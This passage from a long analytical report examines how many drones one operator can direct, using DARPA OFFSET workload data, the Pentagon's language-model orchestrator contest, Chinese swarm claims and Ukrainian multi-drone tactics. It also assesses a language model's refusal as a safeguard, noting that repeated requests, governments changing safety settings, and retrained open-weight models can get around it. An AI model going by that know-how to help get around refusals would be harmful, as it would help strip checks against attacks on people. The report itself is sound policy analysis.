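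The table shows six of the twelve shifts. The percentages come from the paper's counts. The robot numbers include every robot assigned to a shift, which is more than were active at any one time.

| Shift, November 2021 | Commanders | Real robots | Simulated robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 1 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
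| 16th, 10:00 | 1 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 1 | 118 planned, 81 after restarts | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 2 | 140 | 50 | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest share of overload came during a shift that rain had forced into a hotel conference room, when the commander had only 26 simulated robots. Overload clearly did not rise in step with the number of robots, which is consistent with commands to groups taking the same effort regardless of group size. But the shifts also differed in commander, mission, weather and equipment faults, so comparing them can't establish that explanation.

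Faults seem to have mattered more than the number of robots. On 17 November the mobile-phone network linking the robots kept failing, and restarting it meant restarting the dispatcher and every robot too. The commander's longest period of overload came during these failures, while he or she was trying to get 30 simulated robots to work. Later in the shift, in high winds, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky just as the display stopped updating. The remaining drones of that model all needed attention at once, an example of correlated demand. Colleagues urged the commander to recall them, but the commander couldn't issue the orders until the data came back.

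The commanders' own accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose robots and had to pick each one by hand. The same commander said "we were flying blind" about giving orders when position data was half a minute or more out of date.

The 3% figure is rough. The headset had no eye tracker, and the researchers' own tracker didn't fit under it, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from an earlier model of a person supervising a single large unmanned aircraft. One of the commanders had ranked vision as the biggest part of the job, and a fixed average can't show moments when there was too much to look at. Speech data was missing from several shifts, and the noise meter failed at some point in every one. But stress raises heart rate, and the researchers think this made the physical part of the score too high. The true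 share of overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

A manageable workload also doesn't mean the robots did the job well. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders successfully completed their missions. Walker and colleagues more cautiously write that the operator could "generally achieve at least some of the scenario objectives each mission". The team changed the mission, the plan and the equipment as it went along, so it never compared the same task with 25, 50 and 100 robots, and we don't know how much the last forty robots added.

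### Testing "one person, 100 robots"

Unmanned Systems Technology's *Drone Swarm Control Solution Demonstrated in DARPA Field Exercise* (2022) reported that a single operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones, and C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* gave the same figures. None of the fourteen shifts that Adams and colleagues list has that combination, but the team worked twenty shifts in all, so the claim may describe one of the others.

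The largest swarm on the list, on 18 November, had two commanders. One took the west of the town and the other the east, and they called out to each other before sending robots near the boundary. The team put 140 real robots in the launch area and later added 50 simulated ones. (One passage in the paper implies 60, but its table and its detailed account of the shift both give 50.) Together, the commanders deployed 110 different robots.

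The best-documented large run with one commander took place on the visitors' day, with 91 real robots. The commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The total reached 103 different robots only after the team added simulated ones. Walker and colleagues report a peak of 226 robots under one commander, which must include simulated robots because the team never fielded that many real ones.

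Simulated robots are easier to direct in some ways, since they don't crash or block one another and they always carry out their orders. But mixing them with real ones caused a problem, because the dispatcher assigned both kinds to the same tactic. Once, a commander had to pick out only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

The commanders were also unusually familiar with the system. Both were developers who had been on the project since October 2017, and each used the display for three to eight hours in a typical week. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, Raytheon promised control of a large swarm "with minimal training". The workload study can't support that promise, because it didn't test anyone new to the system.

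The printed tags removed one of the hardest parts of the commander's job, which is deciding from a blurry picture whether someone is a fighter or a civilian. A camera either reads a tag or misses it, and the software looks up what the tag stands for. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. The programme tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network couldn't carry many of them. A commander who had to check each case by eye would probably manage far fewer robots.

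### The people behind the ratio

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but many other people helped run it. Before each shift, team members carried the robots to the launch area, spread them out and switched them on, often with help from the off-duty commander. Someone else set up the dispatcher and checked its network connection. During the shift, safety spotters watched the sky and the streets, and other people changed batteries. According to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, the spotters carried phones that vibrated when a robot came too close, because nobody could track them all by eye. So many drones were neutralised early in the exercise that the team added a "mobile medic", who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to put them back in play.

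Other people also helped decide what the robots should do. Adams and colleagues mention a team member who chose which plan and tactics to issue and told the commander, for instance, which building to survey. Both commanders said these conversations added to their workload. At those moments the commander was carrying out someone else's decision, so the number of robots per decision-maker was lower than the headline figure of about a hundred.

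Adams and colleagues describe the crew's jobs but not how many people did them. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes per battery, so keeping 80 of them in the air for an hour would take roughly 240 to 480 batteries. If each battery change took one minute, this work would fully occupy four to eight people. The team needed fewer changes than this because its drones didn't all fly continuously.

Launch space was another limit. A commander can assign five drones with two clicks, but the drones can still block one another as they leave a shared launch area. Brown (2023) studied this problem in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. Each exercise brought a larger swarm, but the launch area did not always grow enough to give each robot more room, and the robots needed wide gaps between them because of GPS errors.

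This evidence bears on Russell's claim that autonomous weapons would need no support personnel. OFFSET greatly raised the number of machines one operator could direct, but it gave the crew more work. Some of that work protected people or allowed the drones to be reused, and a group that cared about neither could skip it. The group would still have to move, charge and set out every machine, so a large swarm would need either more than one person or a lot of time.

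### What the team can fairly claim

The team has a good reply to much of this. Aircraft with one pilot also have ground crews, but the crews don't fly the plane. Adams and colleagues asked whether one person could supervise the swarm, and one person did, in shifts of up to three and a half hours, sometimes in near-freezing weather or strong wind. The commander's score stayed in the normal range about 97% of the time. Many of the worst moments came from network failures or demonstrations for visitors, and better equipment should reduce the network failures. Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it without directing each player's every step.

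So the "Yes!" holds for two experienced developers, about ninety real robots and a mission that started from a prepared plan. Ninety robots is still roughly ten times as many as people manage when they direct each robot individually.

Northrop Grumman's results make it less likely that this depended on a single design. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 174 real robots at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user gave commands by gesture, and the robots passed messages directly to one another instead of through a central mobile-phone mast. However, the swarm took part mainly in the first phase of the mission, which suited group commands best, at least in Raytheon BBN's shifts. The count of 174 also doesn't show how many robots were doing useful work at any moment. Before the exercise,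 Janes reported that both companies would try to have one operator control more than 200 robots.

Taranta and colleagues are unusually clear about the other people involved, dividing the human team into a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitors the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. With just one person in each role, the ratio of people to robots would be about one to thirty-five. They also cite an earlier experiment with a more modest claim, which counts both of the people who controlled its fifty aircraft.

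### Later claims from China

The highest ratio claimed in a military test since then comes from China. According to the Asia Society (2026), Chinese state television reported on 20 January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, in a story about a test by the military's National University of Defense Technology. The drones reportedly divide tasks among themselves and switch between scouting, diversion and attack. NDTV and other outlets repeated the claim, but they all relied on that one broadcast, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

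DroneXL (2026) adds that the 200 drones were fixed-wing aircraft launched simultaneously from several vehicles. The one-to-200 ratio leaves out the people who loaded and drove those vehicles. The reports also don't establish how many commands the soldier gave, how long the flight lasted, or how many drones finished their tasks. Without those facts, it's impossible to tell whether the soldier supervised the swarm or started a prepared plan and watched it run.

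China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, claims that one person can control 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes the system as two launch vehicles carrying 48 drones each, a command vehicle, and a support vehicle for supplies and maintenance. Even with only one person in each vehicle, there would be one person for every 24 drones.

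According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the company's engineers also claim the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls", even with no signal. The figure of 96 is the number of drones the system carries. If the engineers are right, we can learn little about human attention from it, because one person could press the button for a larger number just as easily.

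## Directing drones in plain language: the Pentagon's orchestrator prize

The OFFSET commanders had spent four years helping to build the system they used. In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, offered companies up to $100 million for software that would let any servicemember direct a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by talking or typing. The department calls this software an orchestrator. It turns one person's request into instructions for each machine.

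An orchestrator that worked well would reduce the need for both pilots and training. Someone could then misuse a group of robots with fewer accomplices and less practice.

### What the prize asks for

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched the prize with the US Navy and Special Operations Command's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In its announcement, DIU (2026) asked for software that accepts voice, text and touch, and works with any maker's vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, wants people to direct vehicles by stating the effects, limits, timing and priorities they have in mind, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Clicking through menus is roughly what the OFFSET commanders did. The announcement sets no ratio of operators to vehicles.

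The Warfare Group took over from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), Replicator missed its main delivery goal, but the larger problem is that commanders can't spare one person to fly each drone.

According to the guidance for companies quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the software must work over an intermittent connection and may eventually have to run without cloud access. It must also show operators accurately what they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who believes that forty drones can receive orders when only ten can may give orders that make no sense for the other thirty.

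Companies had until 25 January to apply to the contest, and those the Pentagon selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. Each company has to complete one stage, or sprint, to enter the next, and DIU promised follow-on contracts to those that perform well. The contest has five phases, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV republished as *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. The first involves only software, and real vehicles come later. The late stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

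The Pentagon planned to finish the challenge in about six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, it announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge ended. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), includes no winners, vehicle counts, error rates or workload figures. Max Strasiser, the official who spoke for the programme, is also chief operating officer of a Pentagon effort called Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders set deadlines in December for establishing that command. The Pentagon is thus organising the command before it has published any evidence on how well one person can direct a mixed fleet in plain language.

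### What a language model adds

Older planning software already did much of this job. The table compares the tactics and dispatcher software from OFFSET with what a language model could contribute.

| Part of the job | OFFSET's software in 2021 | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the order | The commander picked a named tactic, and the software filled in default settings | Accepts ordinary sentences, including conditions and priorities |
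| Dividing the task | Followed a template, such as one drone for the roof and four for the walls | Can divide tasks that have no template |
| Assigning units | Matched drones to jobs by camera, battery and distance | Little, because conventional programs do this well |
| Summarising reports | Put an icon on the map for each find | Can condense fifty notices into two sentences and answer questions about them |
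| Flagging exceptions | Showed known problems but missed some faults | Can notice odd combinations of events, but can also miss or invent them |

The sample orders in the Pentagon's guidance vary widely in difficulty. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" hardly needs a language model, because echelon left is a standard diagonal formation that a program could look up in a list. Another order tells the vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait" for further tasking unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. The software has to decide what counts as a threat and how many sensors it can switch off to save power while still watching the line. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses. A human subordinate would ask, or would know from the briefing. A language model could also ask, but it might guess instead, and Breaking Defense describes the goal as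 software that adapts its plan without stopping to ask the human for new instructions.

Spoken commands are more likely to be misunderstood than typed ones. Soldiers would rather speak than type, so they can keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. But voice systems don't work as well as text systems, "fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse even in a quiet room, and battlefields are loud.

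A language model can also help control vehicles from different makers. Scout AI, which sells an orchestrator called Fury, says in a press release that its software reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format that vehicle accepts. Older systems need engineers to write that code by hand. The company says that when one aircraft finds the vehicle it is looking for, Fury redirects the others and arranges the next steps while a person supervises. These are the vendor's own claims, presented without test results.

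Companies disagree about how much to hand over to the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, according to people familiar with the contest, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Anthropic's unsuccessful bid, according to NDTV, would have used its model Claude both to translate commands and to coordinate the fleet, but not to choose targets or make weapons decisions. A model with a broader role saves the operator more work but can fail in more ways.

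### What the tests have measured

Earlier demonstrations are a poor guide to how well an orchestrator would work. According to Defense One, the Navy's SWARM event used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and its LOCUST event used choreographed manoeuvres. DroneDJ (2026) adds that light shows make swarms look more mature than they are, because a military swarm has to share information and adapt.

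Newer tests involve more adaptation, but each has important limits. *UAV-SwarmAgent*, the simulation study of written instructions, used at most five drones and no human operators. The Pentagon's first Swarm Forge experiment, on 8 January 2026, used four real drones. One leader drone directed the other three, which struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. The defence contractor Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one person designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The Pentagon released less than 90 seconds of video, which isn't enough to show how often the system fails. The operator also still made one decision per attacking drone, because there were three targets for three drones.

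The largest number comes from *GURU*, which describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. MSBAI, the company that built the system, also reports that adding an organised store of knowledge and specialised add-ons for different roles raised its success rate at controlling ParaView, a program for displaying scientific data, from 55% to 75%. Operating ParaView isn't much like flying drones, so the figure is only a rough guide to how reliably the system would direct them. Still, failing one task in four after those improvements is a reason to want a check between the instruction and the drones.

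In a more useful test, a newcomer would give spoken orders to several dozen robots while researchers counted the orders the software misunderstood and measured the newcomer's workload the way Adams and colleagues did at OFFSET. The Pentagon's contest may well have produced such data.

### When one misreading reaches every unit

Suppose the software misreads 2% of orders, and an operator is directing fifty drones. If the operator gives each drone its own order and the mistakes are independent, one drone on average will do the wrong thing, and the chance that more than five will is less than one in a thousand. If the operator gives one order to the whole group, the average is still one drone, but there is a 2% chance that all fifty will do the wrong thing and a 98% chance that none will.

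*GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about several systems failing together is a software fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to build the systems differently from one another. A second copy of the same language model is therefore a weak check on the first, since both are likely to misread a sentence in the same way.

A shared mistake is easier to correct in one respect, because one new order can fix it for all fifty drones, but only if the operator notices in time and the drones can still receive orders. In the Swarm Forge test the strikes were almost simultaneous, so an operator who saw the first one go wrong would have had very little time to stop the others.

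Checking the plan before the drones leave is safer, but it takes longer with more drones. In an invented example, an operator who gives fifty drones separate orders at 10 seconds each needs 500 seconds. With a language model, one order to the whole group takes 10 seconds, however many drones there are. If the operator then spends 8 seconds reading each drone's part of the plan, the total is 410 seconds, and the model has saved less than a fifth of the time.

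The operator could instead read ten of the fifty parts, chosen at random, which takes 80 seconds. If the software misread the whole order, the mistake is in every part, so reading any one of them would reveal it. But if the software made a separate mistake for each of just three drones, ten random checks would miss all three about half the time.

They depend on the operator recognising the mistake. If the software sends all fifty drones to the wrong warehouse, each route still looks sensible. Operators would probably catch more of these errors if the software named the warehouse it had selected before showing any routes than if they looked more closely at the routes. Pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers for the same reason.

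A reckless operator can skip all of this and keep the time saved, but then has a 2% chance of losing the whole attempt to one misreading. Bystanders may also suffer harm that even the operator didn't intend.

### Simulation, hard limits and confirmation

Running the plan in simulation first can show that two drones will collide or that a battery won't last. The OFFSET team rehearsed its mission plans this way when it could. If the operator meant a different warehouse, though, the simulation won't reveal the mistake, because the drones can reach the wrong one without any problem. Simulation also takes time, and it is only as accurate as its information about the place the drones are going.

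Hard limits are rules outside the language model that can block an action. In *GURU*, the language model only translates what people want into a structured format. A separate rules engine then checks every consequential action against fixed limits, including units of measurement, and can veto it. A validated physics program or similar reference makes the final decision. For drones, a unit check could catch an altitude of 400 feet that had been wrongly changed to 400 metres. An area limit could stop a swarm from leaving a test range, but neither check would catch a wrong target inside the permitted area.

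MSBAI's evidence for this design is strongest in engineering. Its full workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74%, over 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the rules layer, one measure of the simulations' quality changed by 13 percentage points. So the rules help, at least in a field where engineers know the physics and can write down what a good answer looks like. It's much harder to write a rule that separates a fighter from a civilian. Whoever runs the system also controls the rules, and a person planning an attack would have no reason to keep any that got in the way.

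The remaining reply is to have a person confirm the critical steps. *GURU* has people approve consequential actions, and a person chose the targets in the Swarm Forge test. Confirmation limits how many robots one person can direct, since fifty separate decisions take about fifty times as long as one. Letting the person approve all fifty at once would remove the delay but also most of the protection.

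Anthropic's bid relied on a person who could monitor the system and stop it if necessary, a source told Bloomberg in the article NDTV republished. Donovan said in DIU's announcement that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Both require a working connection once the machines have left. In its own guidance, the Pentagon expects connections to fail, so any action that needs a person's approval would have to be approved before launch or wait until the link returned.

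### Whether a refusing model could replace a refusing pilot

People asked to join an attack can refuse or report it, and that check weakens when one operator replaces many pilots. A language model might restore some of that check, since every order would pass through it and its developer could train it to refuse harmful ones.

The protection would work differently from the protection that a group of people provides. If each of fifty pilots independently has a 2% chance of refusing an order, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64%. Fifty drones that take orders through one model depend on a single decision. A model that refused 64% of the time would match the pilots on the first attempt, but the operator could ask again. If each attempt were independent, the chance that the model would accept the order at least once in five attempts would be about 89%. A model that refused every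 time would be stricter than any group of pilots. Consistency therefore matters far more for a model than for a person, and a small gap in the model's training can undo the protection completely.

The model also has to recognise what it is helping with. Google, OpenAI and others were competing to build a system that turns a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into a digital instruction, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. That word alone gives a model no reason to refuse. Restricting a model to translation, as OpenAI reportedly did, keeps it away from decisions about targets, but may also keep it from seeing information that would lead it to object. A model that coordinated the entire mission would know more, but would also do more to help carry out the attack.

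A pilot who refuses can warn somebody, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can similarly keep records of requests, close accounts and contact the police. These measures are probably the most useful part of the safeguard against private misuse, but the company can't take them when the model runs on the user's own computer.

Companies can also refuse to take part. Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the contest, after the Pentagon had accepted its proposal. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision, and a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that suited its models. The contest continued with OpenAI, Palantir and xAI among the companies involved. One supplier's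 refusal does little when others can do the same job, unlike a pilot's refusal, which can stop a plan that needs every pilot.

Governments can also bargain over what a model refuses. Google's later agreement to supply AI for classified work includes guardrails against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight. But The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that these guardrails are advisory and that the government can request changes to the safety settings. There is a fair military argument for this, since a model that wrongly refused a lawful order mid-mission could leave every drone that depended on it without instructions at once. Yet the accomplice argument is most convincing for illegal orders from people in power, who are also best placed to get the settings changed.

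Freely downloadable models greatly weaken the safeguard against private misuse. Anyone with a copy of such a model can retrain it, and its developer can't see the requests or withdraw the copy. An attacker also doesn't need the best model, since turning a short order into instructions for a few drones is a fairly modest task. Even if every language model always refused, older methods would still work. OFFSET's commanders sent five drones to survey a building with two clicks, and drones can follow a fixed flight plan without a language model.

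Refusal should therefore work best against people who act on impulse or lack technical skill, and who would use a commercial service because it is easy. These people also gain the most from plain-language control. A patient group with a programmer could avoid using a model that refuses, though the group would still have to find, charge and launch the drones.

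## Ukraine: one pilot for several drones

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones and about as many pilots. By the summer of 2026, one Ukrainian unit was assigning up to five bomber drones to a single pilot. Software does most of the flying on such missions, but a person still takes over for the last few minutes, and those minutes largely determine how many drones one pilot can direct.

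### The airfield strike

Ukraine's Security Service spent more than a year and a half preparing the June attack, Operation Spiderweb. Volodymyr Zelensky said in an address on the evening of the attack that it had used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved" (President of Ukraine, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory*, 2025). The Security Service gives the same number of drones in *June 1, 2025* and claims that they attacked four airfields simultaneously and destroyed 41 aircraft. Both accounts come from the same government, so neither independently confirms the other, but Zelensky had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of pilots.

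The drones were FPV ("first-person view") models, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. According to Janes, their software could also fly them to pre-programmed points without a pilot steering, and the pilots probably took manual control near the targets. The Security Service said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI.

One likely reason for using about 117 pilots is that the drones attacked together. If every drone needs a person for the last part of its flight, two drones can share a pilot only if they arrive at different times. The plan to attack all at once therefore created correlated demand for pilots.

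The operation also counts against the accomplice argument, since needing 117 pilots didn't stop it. At the made-up 2% risk per person used earlier, the chance that none of them refused or informed would be about 9%. The plan stayed secret, so probably either the risk per person was much lower or few of the pilots knew the plan early enough to give it away. One success isn't enough to tell which, but a wartime security service can choose its people carefully, which would lower the risk.

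### Group control

In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, the ministry describes a system that lets one operator direct a group of drones:

1. The operator marks an area on a map.
2. Software calculates a route for every drone in the group and keeps the routes from colliding.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination by themselves, without GPS.
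4. The operator watches the whole group on one interface and switches between drones with a click.
5. In the final minutes of the mission, the operator steers by hand.

The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, were among the first to use the system regularly, to carry cargo to the front. The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but gives no totals. Deliveries could also have doubled because the battalion received more drones, had better weather or assigned more people. Deliveries per person, counting the people who load the drones, would be a better test of the system's effect. The ministry also has a reason to pick a flattering figure, because it is trying to expand the system's use.

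It also describes the drones as invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is too strong. Flying without GPS protects them against GPS jamming, but the operator still needs a working link to switch between drones and steer them. The ministry credits "secure communications" for that link.

### One pilot and five bombers

Lasar's Group is a Ukrainian drone unit with crews along the entire front. LB.ua (2026) reports that its pilots had destroyed equipment worth $14 billion by April 2026. The unit had started publicising itself about six months earlier to attract the recruits and money it needed to grow.

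Lasar's Group's heavy bombers can take more than 25 minutes to reach a target and as long to return. If people fly the whole way, a mass raid needs a pilot for each drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, which summarises an August 2026 report by the defence outlet Oboronka. With route-planning software, the group assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike, then moves on to the next.

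Suppose the flight takes 25 minutes each way and the pilot needs five minutes at the destination. A pilot who flies the whole way is busy for all 55 minutes. If software flies both legs, the interaction time is five minutes, and the fan-out equation gives a theoretical limit of 55 ÷ 5, or 11 drones.

There are several plausible reasons why five is well below that limit. Eleven drones would keep the pilot busy every minute and have to arrive exactly five minutes apart. Five drones take up 25 of the 55 minutes, which leaves time for a late arrival or a second attempt. The unit may also run out of bombers, or people to prepare them, before it runs out of pilot time.

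The limit depends heavily on how far the drones fly. The table shows the same calculation for shorter trips and for a pilot who needs only two minutes per drone.

| Flight time each way | Limit with 5 minutes of attention | Limit with 2 minutes of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 drones | 6 drones |
| 15 minutes | 7 drones | 16 drones |
| 25 minutes | 11 drones | 26 drones |

A ratio from long bombing flights is therefore a poor guide to drones that fly for only a few minutes. Arrival times matter just as much. If five drones arrive together and each needs five minutes of the pilot's time, the last one waits 20 minutes. The ministry's cargo drones take off one after another, which should spread out their arrivals.

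For reconnaissance, the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering sells modules that let a Mavic, a small camera drone, fly to an observation point, stay there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The pilot only turns the camera, so one pilot can run several drones, Euromaidan Press reports. A person or software still has to look at the pictures. Sine Engineering's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy.

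### From nine people to three

Swarmer, a company whose software coordinates groups of drones, also automates the approach to the target. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the software, which Ukrainian forces first used to lay mines and later for strikes. With it, a planner, a navigator and an operator can run an operation that would otherwise need nine people.

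A typical group has three drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, another summary of the Journal's report, describes one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the area to search and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video. The drones then decide when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, battery level and remaining munitions. The operator doesn't have to steer any of them, and can transmit to the group only once a minute.

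With three drones, the operator-to-unit ratio is one to three. Counting the planner and navigator too, there is one person per drone, down from three. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the word "swarm" implies. Some units have launched eight drones together, which would mean between two and three drones per person if the team stayed at three.

| System | Drones per operator | Other people involved | What the operator still does |
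|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield strike, 2025 | About 1 | Helpers inside Russia, number not public | Probably steered near the target |
| Swarmer, 2025 | Usually 3, up to 8 in use | A planner and a navigator | Sets the area and orders strikes |
| Lasar's Group, 2026 | Up to 5 | Ground crew, number not reported | Lines up each strike |
| Ministry's group control, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Steers in the final minutes |

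Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, but by September 2025 it had tested groups of no more than 25 and was preparing a test with 100. The company also reports more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). That total doesn't show how many missions involved a group of drones, or how large the groups were. Swarmer sold shares on Nasdaq in March 2026, so it has a reason to present its results favorably to investors as well as customers. Even so, its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, acknowledges that cooperative autonomy has not become widespread.

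Once the operator has less work to do, communication between the drones may become the next limit on the size of a group. At one stage, Swarmer's drones overloaded their network by exchanging too much information. If every drone exchanges data with every other, three drones form three pairs, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. Engineers can reduce the load by having drones share less or broadcast to several others at once.

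### A swarm or a mass launch

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) reserves the word "swarm" for autonomous machines that carry out a common mission with limited human control, though news reports often use it for any large group of drones. A hundred drones that take off together and follow pre-programmed routes are a salvo, but they are much closer to a swarm if they exchange information and redistribute targets after losses. People on the ground may not be able to tell a swarm from drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating.

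Kupriienko defines a swarm more strictly, as a group in which every member has complete information about all the others and can make its own decisions, with no leader and no single point of failure.

These arrangements differ in what happens when drones are lost. Suppose ten drones set out to search ten fields and three break down. In a salvo, three fields go unsearched. If one person directs the group, that person has to notice the gap and send other drones. In a swarm, the remaining seven divide up the unsearched fields themselves. A swarm therefore saves the most attention when things go wrong, which is when the OFFSET commanders were busiest.

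By this test, Russia's raids with Shaheds, long-range drones that destroy themselves on impact, are salvos. Zelensky said that Russia had launched nearly 500 attack drones the night before the airfield strike. According to Militarnyi, Shaheds generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that hundreds of them coordinate targets with one another or reorganise an attack in flight. As with a drone light show, we would learn almost nothing about human attention from a high number of drones per operator in one of these raids. Russia makes thousands of such drones a month, and that production matters far more than any reduction in the number of pilots. This fits the sceptics' view that the supply of machines is the main constraint.

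The airfield strike was not a swarm either, since Militarnyi says the drones did not act as a collective. It attributes the strike's success to logistics, deception, timing and choice of targets. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* similarly distinguishes between Iran's reliance on mass, Ukraine's reliance on audacity, and American research into swarms that adapt. The ministry's group control is harder to classify. Its software coordinates the routes, but the ministry doesn't describe drones taking over one another's tasks. Based on that description, it is a planned group with a pilot involved at the end. Swarmer's drones are closer to a swarm because they divide roles and adjust to losses, but in August 2026 Militarnyi still described such combat groups as small and tactical.

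### Autonomy that doesn't raise the ratio

Much of Ukraine's work on autonomy aims to get drones past jamming, whether or not that reduces the number of pilots needed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. If a pilot needs two flights per successful strike instead of six, the same number of flights produces three times as many successful strikes. The operator-to-unit ratio doesn't reflect this gain, because the pilot still flies one drone at a time.

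Some units also avoid jamming without autonomy, by using fibre-optic drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing cable instead of by radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot still has to fly the drone, so the cable leaves no more time for a second one. If the rest of the army is moving the same way, direct control may be growing alongside group control.

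Cost is another reason to keep pilots. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone that can find and attack a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-flying drone that locks on to a target by itself. He argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which makes a lock-on module, prefers to add such modules to cheap drones. Each man recommends what his own company sells. The better choice depends on whether a unit is shorter on pilots or money, and a group with plenty of willing pilots would have little reason to pay three or four times as much per drone.

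Automation can increase the number of people a unit needs. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and takes more people, Euromaidan Press reports. His warning deserves some weight because he uses these systems and it goes against the general enthusiasm. Ground robots lag behind aircraft in autonomy because roads near the front are cratered and unmarked. DevDroid's robots drive themselves only across short stretches where the link fails, and then the operator takes over again.

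### Whether a person should approve every strike

Ukraine maintains that a human operator must always make the final decision to strike, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming*. How this requirement affects the number of drones one operator can direct depends on what the operator has to approve.

An account in the AI Incident Database describes two soldiers checking a drone's imagery against a digital map and agreeing that they had found the right building. One of them then flipped a switch, and the drone finished the attack alone, even after it lost contact with them. Software steered the drone, but two people still gave it their full attention. An operator who needs two minutes to check each target can approve at most thirty strikes an hour, however many drones are waiting.

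Approving an area removes that limit. Kupriienko gives the example of ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks within a marked zone. The person who assigns the task is responsible for making sure that no civilians are inside, as with rocket artillery. But civilians can enter the zone after the operator has checked it, and their safety then depends on what the drones can recognise.

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets and still relied on people. Recognition has probably improved in the eighteen months since. CSIS reports that software extended the range at which drones recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. However, the longer range doesn't help much in identifying who is driving a vehicle.

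A swarm that makes a mistake is also hard to correct. Kupriienko says an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes an operator who can abort the mission. Both can be true if the operator can call off the whole group but can't correct individual drones in time. Since the operator can transmit only once a minute, even an order to abort could be almost a minute late.

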